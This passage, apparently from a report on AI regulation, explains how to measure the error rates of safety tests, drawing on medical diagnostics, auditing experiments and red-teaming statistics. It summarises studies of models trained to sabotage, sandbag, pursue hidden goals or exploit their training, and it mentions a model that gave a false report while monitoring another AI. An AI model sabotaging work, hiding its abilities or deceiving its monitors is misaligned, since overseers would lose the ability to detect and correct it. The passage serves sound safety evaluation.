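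The dispute is therefore mostly about who completes the requirement and when. Drafters can reasonably start with a principle if they also name who must turn it into a test and set a date for doing so. Precise rules can go out of date more slowly if drafters separate the lasting parts from the rest. The limit in the Chinese standard stays fixed while the assessor replaces questions every month. Likewise, the robots.txt requirement could keep the same server log and limit for years while the regulator adds new websites and tasks to its collection.

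## Measuring how often a test is wrong

To measure how often the robots.txt test passes an agent that ignores robots.txt, a tester needs agents that other evidence has already shown to ignore it. If the tester uses the test's own results to decide which agents are disobedient, the measured error rate will be zero, however bad the test is. Measuring how often the test fails an obedient agent likewise requires agents already known to obey. So measuring sensitivity or specificity requires a set of models whose true status is known independently of the test.

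### Reference standards in medicine

This problem arose in medicine long before it arose in AI. To measure a new blood test's accuracy, a company gives it to a group of patients and also uses the best available method, called the reference standard, to determine which of them have the disease. The reference standard may be an older test, a combination of tests, or waiting to see who falls ill. American practice follows the Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which says that the reference standard must not take the new test's result into account.

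The guidance works through an example with 220 patients. The new test correctly gave a positive result for 44 of the 51 patients who had the disease, or 86.3 percent, and a negative result for 168 of the 169 who did not, or 99.4 percent. The FDA asks companies to report both figures as fractions and as percentages, each with a 95 percent confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 studies out of 100. The interval is 74.3 to 93.2 percent for patients with the disease and 96.7 to 99.9 percent for those without it. The first interval is much wider, partly because only 51 patients had the disease.

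A company without a reference standard should not use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity." It can compare its test with another imperfect test, but this measures only agreement, and the guidance warns that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." The same warning applies to a developer who defends an automated grader by reporting how often it agrees with another grader.

Studies also make a diagnostic test look better than it is when they compare very sick people with very healthy ones, because they leave out the hard cases in between. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated performance about threefold. Likewise, a safety test that can tell a blatantly dangerous model from a very mild one may do badly on the models a regulator receives.

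### When the reference standard is itself wrong

Early in the Covid pandemic, researchers judged chest scans against a single PCR test. The scans flagged 97 percent of people with a positive PCR result but cleared only 25 percent of those with a negative one. PCR misses some early infections, so, as Pavlou and colleagues explain, some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been real infections. The 25 percent figure may therefore understate how well the scans recognise healthy people.

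Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are harmful. An expert labels them all and gets 10 percent of each kind wrong, so she labels 18 of the 20 harmful answers and 8 of the 80 harmless ones as harmful, 26 in total. Somebody then checks a flawless classifier (a program that sorts answers into harmful and harmless) against her labels. The classifier flags only 18 of the 26 answers she labeled harmful, so it appears to miss 31 percent of harmful answers even though it misses none.

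If the expert's own error rates are known, algebra can undo some of the damage. A formula from Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, recovers the true number of harmful answers from her labels:

(100 × 0.9 − 74) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 20

The two 0.9s are her rates of correct labelling for harmful and harmless answers. Someone has to measure those rates against a standard more accurate than the expert, and that standard's own error rates then need measuring too. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews what medical researchers do when they have no better standard. Some combine several imperfect tests under a fixed rule, and some ask a panel of experts to decide each case. Others use latent class models, which treat the true status as unknown and estimate every test's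 error rates together. However, different latent class models can fit the same data well and still give different error rates.

These difficulties get worse when the test and the reference make the same mistakes. A classifier trained on an expert's labels will tend to repeat her errors, so it will look more accurate than it is when judged against those labels. If the two err independently, the classifier will look less accurate than it is. For the common case in which both the test and the reference depend on unreliable expert readings, *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends having several experts read the same material to measure how unreliable the readings are. An AI developer could easily do the same.

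A valid recheck of a classifier's answers against an expert's has to include some of the cases on which the two agree, because both may have made the same mistake. For this reason, the FDA rejects the practice of rechecking only the cases on which they disagree.

### Errors per output and errors per model

A classifier has an error rate per output. A regulatory test gives one verdict on a whole model, so its error rate is per model and can be very different from the per-output rate.

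Suppose a classifier replaces the server log in testing the requirement that allows a browsing agent two breaches in 1,000 tasks. If the classifier correctly clears 99 percent of the tasks in which the agent behaved, it will report about ten false breaches for a perfectly obedient agent. That agent's chance of passing, with two or fewer reported breaches, is about 0.3 percent.

Now take a classifier that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all real breaches, and an agent that breaches the rule in 2 percent of tasks. The classifier records about ten of the agent's twenty breaches, so the agent also has about a 0.3 percent chance of passing. A classifier that sounds hopeless has produced a test with excellent specificity, at least against agents this bad. (Both calculations assume that the classifier's errors on different tasks are independent.)

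In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report an audit whose error rate was low for individual transcripts but much higher for whole models. An AI agent at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, audited five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. The agent almost always scored individual transcripts of sabotage correctly, but its overall results exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because those transcripts got lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

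Readers of a paper on a safety classifier should therefore check whether its sample size counts answers or models. Ten thousand labelled answers from three models give a precise error rate for answers, but the sample still includes only three models.

### Why a single score is not enough

Some benchmarks combine the two error rates into one number, so a test that cannot tell safe from unsafe can still score well. R-Judge is a set of 571 stored records of AI agents at work, and a model has to judge whether each record is unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Judge on models released in 2024 and 2025 and compared them with a rule that answers "unsafe" every time. The rule scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

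R-Judge's main score, F1, makes this possible. F1 combines precision, the share of records called unsafe that really are, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the inspector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. An inspector who calls every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, so recall is 1 and precision is 0.527. The F1 score is then 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. Clearing a safe record improves F1 only by avoiding a false alarm, which would lower precision. The score for calling everything unsafe also rises with the share of unsafe records, and would be 0.947 if 90 percent were unsafe.

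The published results for individual models show that two models can have nearly the same F1 score but make very different errors. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97 percent of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. The F1 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also works out at about 0.70, but that model called almost every record unsafe, so it caught practically all the unsafe records and cleared only 4 percent of the safe ones.

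Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is a better measure because the empty rule scores only 0.5. But it doesn't show which kind of error an inspector makes. Both o3-mini and GPT-4.1 have a balanced accuracy of 0.76. Figures from Wang, Han and colleagues imply that o3-mini caught about 55 percent of the unsafe records, while GPT-4.1 caught about 91 percent but cleared only 61 percent of the safe ones. A regulator who mostly fears false passes would want GPT-4.1 as the inspector, and a developer worried about false fails would want o3-mini. Neither could choose from the combined score, so a report on a test has to give both rates.

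### Where known cases come from

To measure how often a test misjudges a model, a tester needs models already known to be compliant or non-compliant. The most direct way to get a non-compliant model is to train one to have a particular flaw, such as flattering its users. Researchers do this and then see whether a test finds the flaw. They call these models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals that biologists study in place of people.

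Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had also damaged the models. Their scores for ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7 percent of the original model's, and some answered only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for reasons got none. Retraining the models by another method removed much of this damage. One of the nine tools tested also became better at finding the rule, especially in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In other published models, the training had left traces that revealed the flaw to anyone who examined the model's internals. A detection rate measured on planted flaws therefore depends partly on the method used to plant them.

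A tester who has only flawed models can measure only specificity. To measure sensitivity, the tester also needs matched clean models, preferably made from the same original model with similar training but without the flaw. Clean models are hard to certify because the researchers know only that they did not plant a flaw. One of the two clean models in the Anthropic audit gave a clearly false and misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another AI system. Failing that model might have been a false fail under a requirement about sabotage, but not under one about honesty.

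Experts can also label real outputs, though this has the problems already described. They label individual answers, so somebody must still decide how many harmful answers make a model non-compliant. They can judge only what a transcript shows.

Finally, some models have flaws that came to light after release, and these flaws are at least natural. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, mentions a system that would explain how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until it was on the market. But such cases are a skewed sample, because developers have a chance to fix the flaws that their tests catch. The failures that reach the public are disproportionately the ones that existing tests miss, so judging those tests by these failures will make them look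 worse than they are. A model with no reported failures may also still be non-compliant. Medical studies have a similar problem when they don't follow patients for long enough. In studies of scans for early multiple sclerosis, Pavlou and colleagues report, shorter follow-up distorted both error rates. A patient who falls ill after the study ends is counted as healthy, and the scan that caught the disease early is counted as mistaken.

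A test's error rate is easier to measure for some requirements. Obeying robots.txt, for example, is a matter of behaviour, so a tester can run an agent on far more tasks than the official test uses, read the server logs, and treat the result as the reference standard for the shorter test. The tester can also produce as many disobedient agents as needed by instructing some to ignore the file. These agents may break the rule more crudely than agents that do so without being told to, but the tester can be sure whether they break it. This method works only if the behaviour shows up in the log, and there is often no similar record for the worst hazards.

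### What auditing experiments have found

In an auditing experiment, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams were given a model whose hidden goal was to exploit the process that scored it during training. Three teams found the goal, according to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

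People cannot repeat such an experiment once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents as auditors instead. On the same flawed model, a single agent succeeded in 13 percent of runs, and a method that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded in 42 percent. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on the auditor. A different agent, which looked for any kind of worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

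Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection, with 56 flawed models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four models trained in different ways. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its flaw, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation as its only tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 22.2 percent on the hardest group of models to 51.3 percent on the easiest. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and an agent using one of the much stronger models available in late 2026 might do considerably better. Because all 56 models were flawed, the experiment cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly report a flaw in a clean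 model.

Two smaller experiments did include clean models, with opposite results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their true abilities during tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had identified one of the two and wrongly flagged all three clean models, some of which had harmless oddities such as switching languages. In a second round, with more powerful methods, they classified two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model clean.

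In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, a human researcher working with the auditing agent correctly classified all five models within two hours. This task was easier because the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues present it as a check on basic cases.

The table gives these results as sensitivity and specificity, the terms used for a regulatory test. Here, sensitivity is the share of clean models that the test clears, and specificity is the share of flawed models that it catches. The intervals come from the exact method, one of the two that the FDA mentions.

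| Experiment | Flawed models caught | 95% interval | Clean models cleared | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, four teams with one model | 3 of 4 tries | 19–99% | No figure | |
| Anthropic, agent looking for any worrying behaviour | 7 of 10 | 35–93% | No figure | |
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 2 of 2 | 16–100% |

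The first interval runs from 19 to 99 percent. If the true success rate were 19 percent, three or more of the four teams would succeed about one time in forty, and if it were 99 percent, at least one would fail about as often. Even this wide range understates the uncertainty, because it treats the four teams as interchangeable and covers only one model. A test that misses most saboteurs could still get the perfect score in the last row. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

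The AuditBench figures are less precise than they look. If its 896 runs were independent, the interval around the agent's 35.5 percent success rate would be about 32 to 39 percent. But the FDA's formulas assume one sample per patient, and here the agent examined each of 56 models 16 times. Success also depended strongly on the behaviour. Using conversation alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If all the runs on each behaviour had come out the same way, the experiment would contain just 14 independent results, and five successes out of 14 give an interval of about 13 to 65 percent. The appropriate interval lies somewhere between these two.

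These experiments may understate how well regulatory tests can work, because the auditors usually did not know what they were looking for, whereas a rule names the behaviour in advance. Anthropic also gave an agent the easier task of writing a test for a specified behaviour. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This is better evidence for Salvador's standard than the open-ended audits are. It also suggests that "the model must not have hidden goals" is a poor requirement, since testing it requires another open-ended search.

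### The shortage of models

To show with 95 percent confidence that a test fails at least 95 percent of non-compliant models, a regulator would need to try it on at least 59 models known to be non-compliant, and the test would have to fail all of them. If its true rate were exactly 95 percent, the chance of 59 correct results in a row would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5 percent. With 58 models, the chance would be slightly over 5 percent. If the test missed one model, the regulator would need 93. To show the same for sensitivity, the share of compliant models that pass, the regulator would also need 59 compliant models, all of which pass.

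The industry does not produce nearly enough models for this. Wang, Han and colleagues assembled a panel of 22 models from nine developers, covering two years of releases. The panel was not a complete count, but even with small models such as Llama-3.1-8B included alongside leading ones, it had well under half of 59. Only some of those models would break any given requirement, and nobody knows for certain which.

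Models with deliberately planted flaws can make up for the shortage of natural cases. AuditBench nearly reaches 59 by itself, but all 56 models in its main results derive from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. A regulator who relies on such a collection is assuming that planted flaws resemble natural ones. The measured rate also may not carry over to a new model. For now, a claim that a test catches 95 percent of non-compliant frontier models can rest only on planted flaws, and anyone who makes the claim should say so.

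### Are there any known cases of deception?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. All three work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would benefit from a reliable detector.

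Part of their argument is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be similar, since it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. If a detector doesn't flag this model, nobody can say whether the detector has made an error.

Role-play causes more confusion. In one scenario from MASK, a published set of honesty tests, the model plays a guard at a secret facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, as the scenario encouraged, but it also described its upright posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed there was a President to deceive. When they asked it who would write prompts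 like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Gemini was told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think the instructions more likely changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answers were honest even though they look like lies.

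Planting the flaw does not settle these questions, because the researchers who trained the model still do not know whether it has an intention or only a habit. Written reasoning is more useful, and Smith and colleagues accept a stated intention to deceive in a current model's reasoning as a generally unambiguous label. But a tester who relied on such statements would have to label any deception without one as honest, and a detector that had learned only to spot the statements would get a perfect score.

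These objections are serious for a requirement that depends on intent, but much weaker for one about conduct. A drafter could require that an agent's report of its actions match the server's log. The log provides an ordinary reference standard, and the requirement covers false reports whether the agent was scheming, careless or playing a part. It would not catch an agent that reports accurately whenever it suspects it is being logged, which is the kind of agent a deception detector is meant to catch.

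## How many trials a result needs

Even with a flawless grader, a test can give the wrong result, because the tester sees only a sample of what the model would do. An agent that breaks a rule once in every 500 tasks may get through a test without breaking it, and an agent that is safe enough to pass may fail by chance. The chance of each mistake depends on how many trials the tester runs and how many failures the test allows.

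### When failures are common

To pass the test in the Chinese standard, a model must give at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000. A model that answers acceptably 88 percent of the time will average 880, and its score will usually fall within about ten of that, so it passes only about 3 percent of the time. A model that answers acceptably 92 percent of the time passes about 99 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for other models, and for a shorter test with the same 90 percent pass mark.

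| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing with 100 answers | Chance of passing with 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 88% | 33% | 3% |
| 90% | 58% | 53% |
| 92% | 82% | 99% |
| 94% | 96% | over 99.9% |

On a graph, each column would form an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs around the pass mark and levels off near 100 percent. The curve for 1,000 answers climbs much more steeply. A perfect test would jump from zero to 100 percent at the pass mark, and adding answers brings the curve closer to that shape.

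A model exactly at the pass mark still passes about half the time, however long the test. The false pass rate therefore depends on how far below the mark a model is. With 1,000 answers and a pass mark of 90 percent, the rate is 3 percent for models at 88 percent, 17 percent for models at 89 percent, and almost half for models just below 90. A drafter who wants a stated error rate has to specify both a level at which models should nearly always pass and a lower level at which they should nearly always fail. Chance will decide many of the results for models between those levels.

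With 1,000 answers, sampling error is small compared with other errors. If the grader wrongly marks 3 percent of acceptable answers as unacceptable and makes no other mistakes, the model at 92 percent appears to be at about 89 percent, and its chance of passing falls from 99 percent to about 23 percent. Adding questions would only measure the wrong figure more precisely, so money for this test would be better spent first on improving the grader or the questions.

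### Choosing the number of trials and the limit

The robots.txt requirement concerns a rarer failure. It allows an agent two breaches in 1,000 tasks. If the agent breaches the rule in a share *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of exactly *k* breaches in *n* tasks is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of *n*. Adding up the chances of zero, one and two breaches gives the chance that the agent passes.

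Suppose the regulator wants to pass agents that breach the rule in 0.1 percent of tasks and fail agents that breach it in 0.5 percent. Four versions of the test would treat the two kinds of agent as follows.

| Tasks | Breaches allowed | Better agent passes | Worse agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 92% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 99% | under 0.1% |

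In the first three rows, changing the limit reduces one error but increases the other. Allowing no breaches fails nearly all of the worse agents, but also almost two-thirds of the better ones. The last row allows the same rate of breaches as the second but uses five times as many tasks, and both errors almost disappear. Once a drafter has specified the two kinds of agent and a tolerable error rate for each, the drafter can calculate the fewest tasks the test needs and the limit on breaches.

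### When a test finds no failures

For the gravest hazards a regulator will hardly want to permit any failures, so the usual evidence is a test in which none occurred. The largest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible follows from a short calculation. A model with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent and taking natural logarithms gives

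*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. A model that fails more often than this would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known in medicine in 1983. In their example, recounted in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler and colleagues, 2002), none of 167 patients had a reaction, but the true risk could still have been as high as 1.8 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications. It restricts the rule to more than 30 patients because the approximation is rough for very small samples. If an AI agent completes 30 tasks without a breach, its true breach rate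 could still be as high as one in ten. After 1,000 tasks without a breach, the rate could still be as high as three in 1,000.

The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators' guidance applies the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Winkler and colleagues object more generally that the rule ignores everything known before the trial. They would combine the result with a prior estimate of the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice for a doctor with experience of similar drugs, but it is harder for an AI regulator to follow, because the developer and its critics may start from very different estimates and nobody has a long record of similar models to show which is closer.

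A rule that permits no failures also fails many compliant models. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the regulator requires 3,000 clean trials. A model with half that failure rate passes only about 22 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a model needs a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the limit. Permitting one or two failures makes the test fairer, but the regulator then needs more trials to keep false passes at 5 percent. It needs about 4,700 trials if the rule permits one failure and 6,300 if it permits two.

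### What a clean result is worth as evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change a regulator's mind. She compares an unsafe model with a safer one that produces harmful answers half as often, and divides the chance of a clean result from the unsafe model by its chance from the safer one. This quotient, the likelihood ratio, is

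[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

where *p* is the unsafe model's harm rate, *r* is the safer model's rate as a fraction of it (here one half), and *n* is the number of prompts. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, the ratio for a clean result is 0.07. A regulator who began with a 50 percent chance that the tested model is unsafe should lower it to about 7 percent. But if the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the regulator should lower the chance only to about 44 percent, because both models would probably have produced a clean result.

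Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ:

*n* ≈ −ln τ ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*)]

Kaur works this out for several harm rates. She also gives the number of prompts needed to bring an unsafe model's chance of a clean result below 5 percent.

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
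| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe model has under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The figure of 299 comes from the same calculation as the 59 models needed to validate a test, but with a rate of 1 percent instead of 5 percent.

Kaur then supposes that nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts. For harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on every prompt would not halve the odds. She concludes that developers and regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular hazard, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures.

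The exact limit matters less than the reasoning. Halving the odds is a weak standard for a grave hazard, and if the regulator wanted to cut them to a tenth, the limit would rise to about 4.6 in 100,000. But the figure of 100,000 prompts is only an assumption, and a tester with ten times as many could reach rates ten times lower.

### The assumptions behind Kaur's limit

Kaur's results hold for a fixed scoring rule. A grader that also counts borderline answers as harmful will find more harmful answers, and a higher rate is easier to test. A drafter could therefore set a limit on a more frequent warning sign, such as answers that give any one step of a dangerous procedure. The regulator would then need evidence that models that rarely give one step almost never give the whole procedure.

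They also assume that the trials are independent. Many benchmarks contain families of prompts that reword one another, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Kaur suggests dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. She presents this as a rough correction. If AdvBench consisted of families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would count as only about 274, too few for the 5 percent standard even at a harm rate of 1 in 100.

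Sampling several answers to one prompt raises the same problem. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of the prompts. That count doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. A rule should therefore specify whether it limits failures per prompt, per answer or per task.

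### Eight benchmarks compared with the standard

Kaur applies these formulas to eight published test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean result on seven of the eight. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, none of the suites is long enough to keep the chance that low. Such a model would get a clean result 73 percent of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 12 percent of the time on the largest suite.

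Comparing the harm rates of two models takes far more prompts than setting an upper limit on the rate for one. Suppose a developer says that its new model lowers the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The suites would detect this difference 15 to 59 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. A requirement that a new model be "safer than its predecessor" therefore takes many prompts to test when both models are already fairly safe.

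This exercise measures the length of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumes the harm rates, and two of the suites do not try to provoke harmful answers. The 250 prompts from XSTest test whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety.

She also argues, against sceptics of benchmarks, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. Her main example gives this only weak support, because a single harmful answer would also suggest the safer model, as she acknowledges. Over 520 prompts, an unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would give about five harmful answers and the safer one between two and three. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean result still suggests the safer model, but one harmful answer suggests the unsafe one and is about 26 times as much evidence. A regulator testing for rare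 hazards should therefore expect to learn much more from a failure than from a clean result.

### Tests that need few repetitions

A tester can learn much more from each trial by searching for failures than by working through a list. In a red-team campaign, an expert tries to provoke the harmful behaviour and adjusts each attempt based on the last. Suppose such a campaign provokes the behaviour in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to find nothing in an acceptable model as in an unsafe one.

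Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If the unsafe model responded harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide the same amount of evidence. Two independent unsuccessful campaigns would cut the odds by a factor of 81, and three by a factor of 729.

Salvador's standard requires a test to do well on both unsafe and acceptable models. This campaign meets it by catching 90 percent of the unsafe models and clearing 90 percent of the acceptable ones. Requiring both therefore directly affects how many trials are needed.

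A campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of models, whether they are safe or unsafe, provides no evidence about a model's safety when it fails. If the rates are 90 percent for unsafe models and 85 percent for safe ones, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failed campaign of the better kind. Developers often publish only an attack success rate, which doesn't show how well the procedure separates safe models from unsafe ones.

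These rates are invented for illustration. Measuring real rates requires models already known to be safe or unsafe, and few exist. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous ability but almost never report how often their procedures bring out that ability.

The repetitions must also be independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. Starting again with a different expert helps, but some flaws are hard for every expert to find, just as the AuditBench agent kept missing the habit of deferring to mistaken users. If a campaign misses a flaw because of how the model hides it, a second campaign of the same kind will probably miss it too, and the factor of 729 will be far too optimistic.

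### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the rare-failure problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that may have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this limit fails about once in ten billion hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even if the program failed once in a billion hours, the average wait with one copy would be over 114,000 years. By the rule of three, that copy would have to run three times as long without failing to show that its failure rate is no higher than one in a billion hours.

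In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. Aviation regulators therefore judge such software largely by how its makers developed it.

AI models can be tested faster than aircraft control programs. A control program has to run for hours in realistic conditions, while a tester can send prompts to thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. Butler and Finelli recognize that some programs can be tested much faster than they are used. They calculate that a program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the same standard after about 1.3 years of testing. Showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a billion prompts would take three billion prompts without a failure, which is a lot of computing but feasible. It would be harder to find three billion prompts that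 differ in relevant ways and to grade the answers reliably.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If three versions each fail independently on one in a million inputs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that if such joint failures were rare enough, a team could test for 100 years without seeing one and still misjudge the failure rate by a factor of hundreds.

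AI developers can make the same mistake by multiplying the failure rates of layered safeguards, because an odd wording that gets past a model may also get past a separate filter. If the model answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, multiplying gives a combined rate of one in a million. But if the same wordings defeat both, the real rate could be close to one in 1,000, and only a test of the two together would show it.

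### Estimating rare failure rates from smaller samples

Several recent methods try to measure rare failures without waiting for them to happen by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 samples, and each is 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the original's estimated rate is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests on five small models, the method's estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

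This partly addresses Kaur's limit, since her proofs assume that the tester draws ordinary, independent trials. Five hundred ordinary trials without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of 6 in 1,000, let alone measure one of 1 in 10,000. Kaur says that a method that needed fewer trials for rare harms would move the boundary.

The method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside tester would need the developer's cooperation to use it. It also relies on another model to judge the answers. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, which is too few to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000.

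The estimates also depend heavily on how a question is worded. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading hatred of foreigners, but 19 percent for a rewording with nearly the same meaning. A precise failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how often the model will fail when a user asks the question differently.

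Other methods vary the prompts instead of the answers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim and colleagues (2026) learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, test more of those, and correct the estimated error rate for the oversampling. For models with error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the standard error was about 1 percent of the estimate. These error rates are well above "five nines", which means one error in 100,000.

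In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose 10 percent of prompts produce very long answers. The method then draws a second batch from around those prompts, and if 10 percent of that batch produce even longer answers, the probability of an answer that long is 1 percent. A few more stages give the probabilities of much rarer events. The method needs only the model's replies, and as few as 200 of them, so a regulator could use it on a closed commercial model. But it generates artificial prompts from a mathematical formula, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a failure will happen in use. They measured runaway length and repetition, which waste computing power, but did not measure dangerous content.

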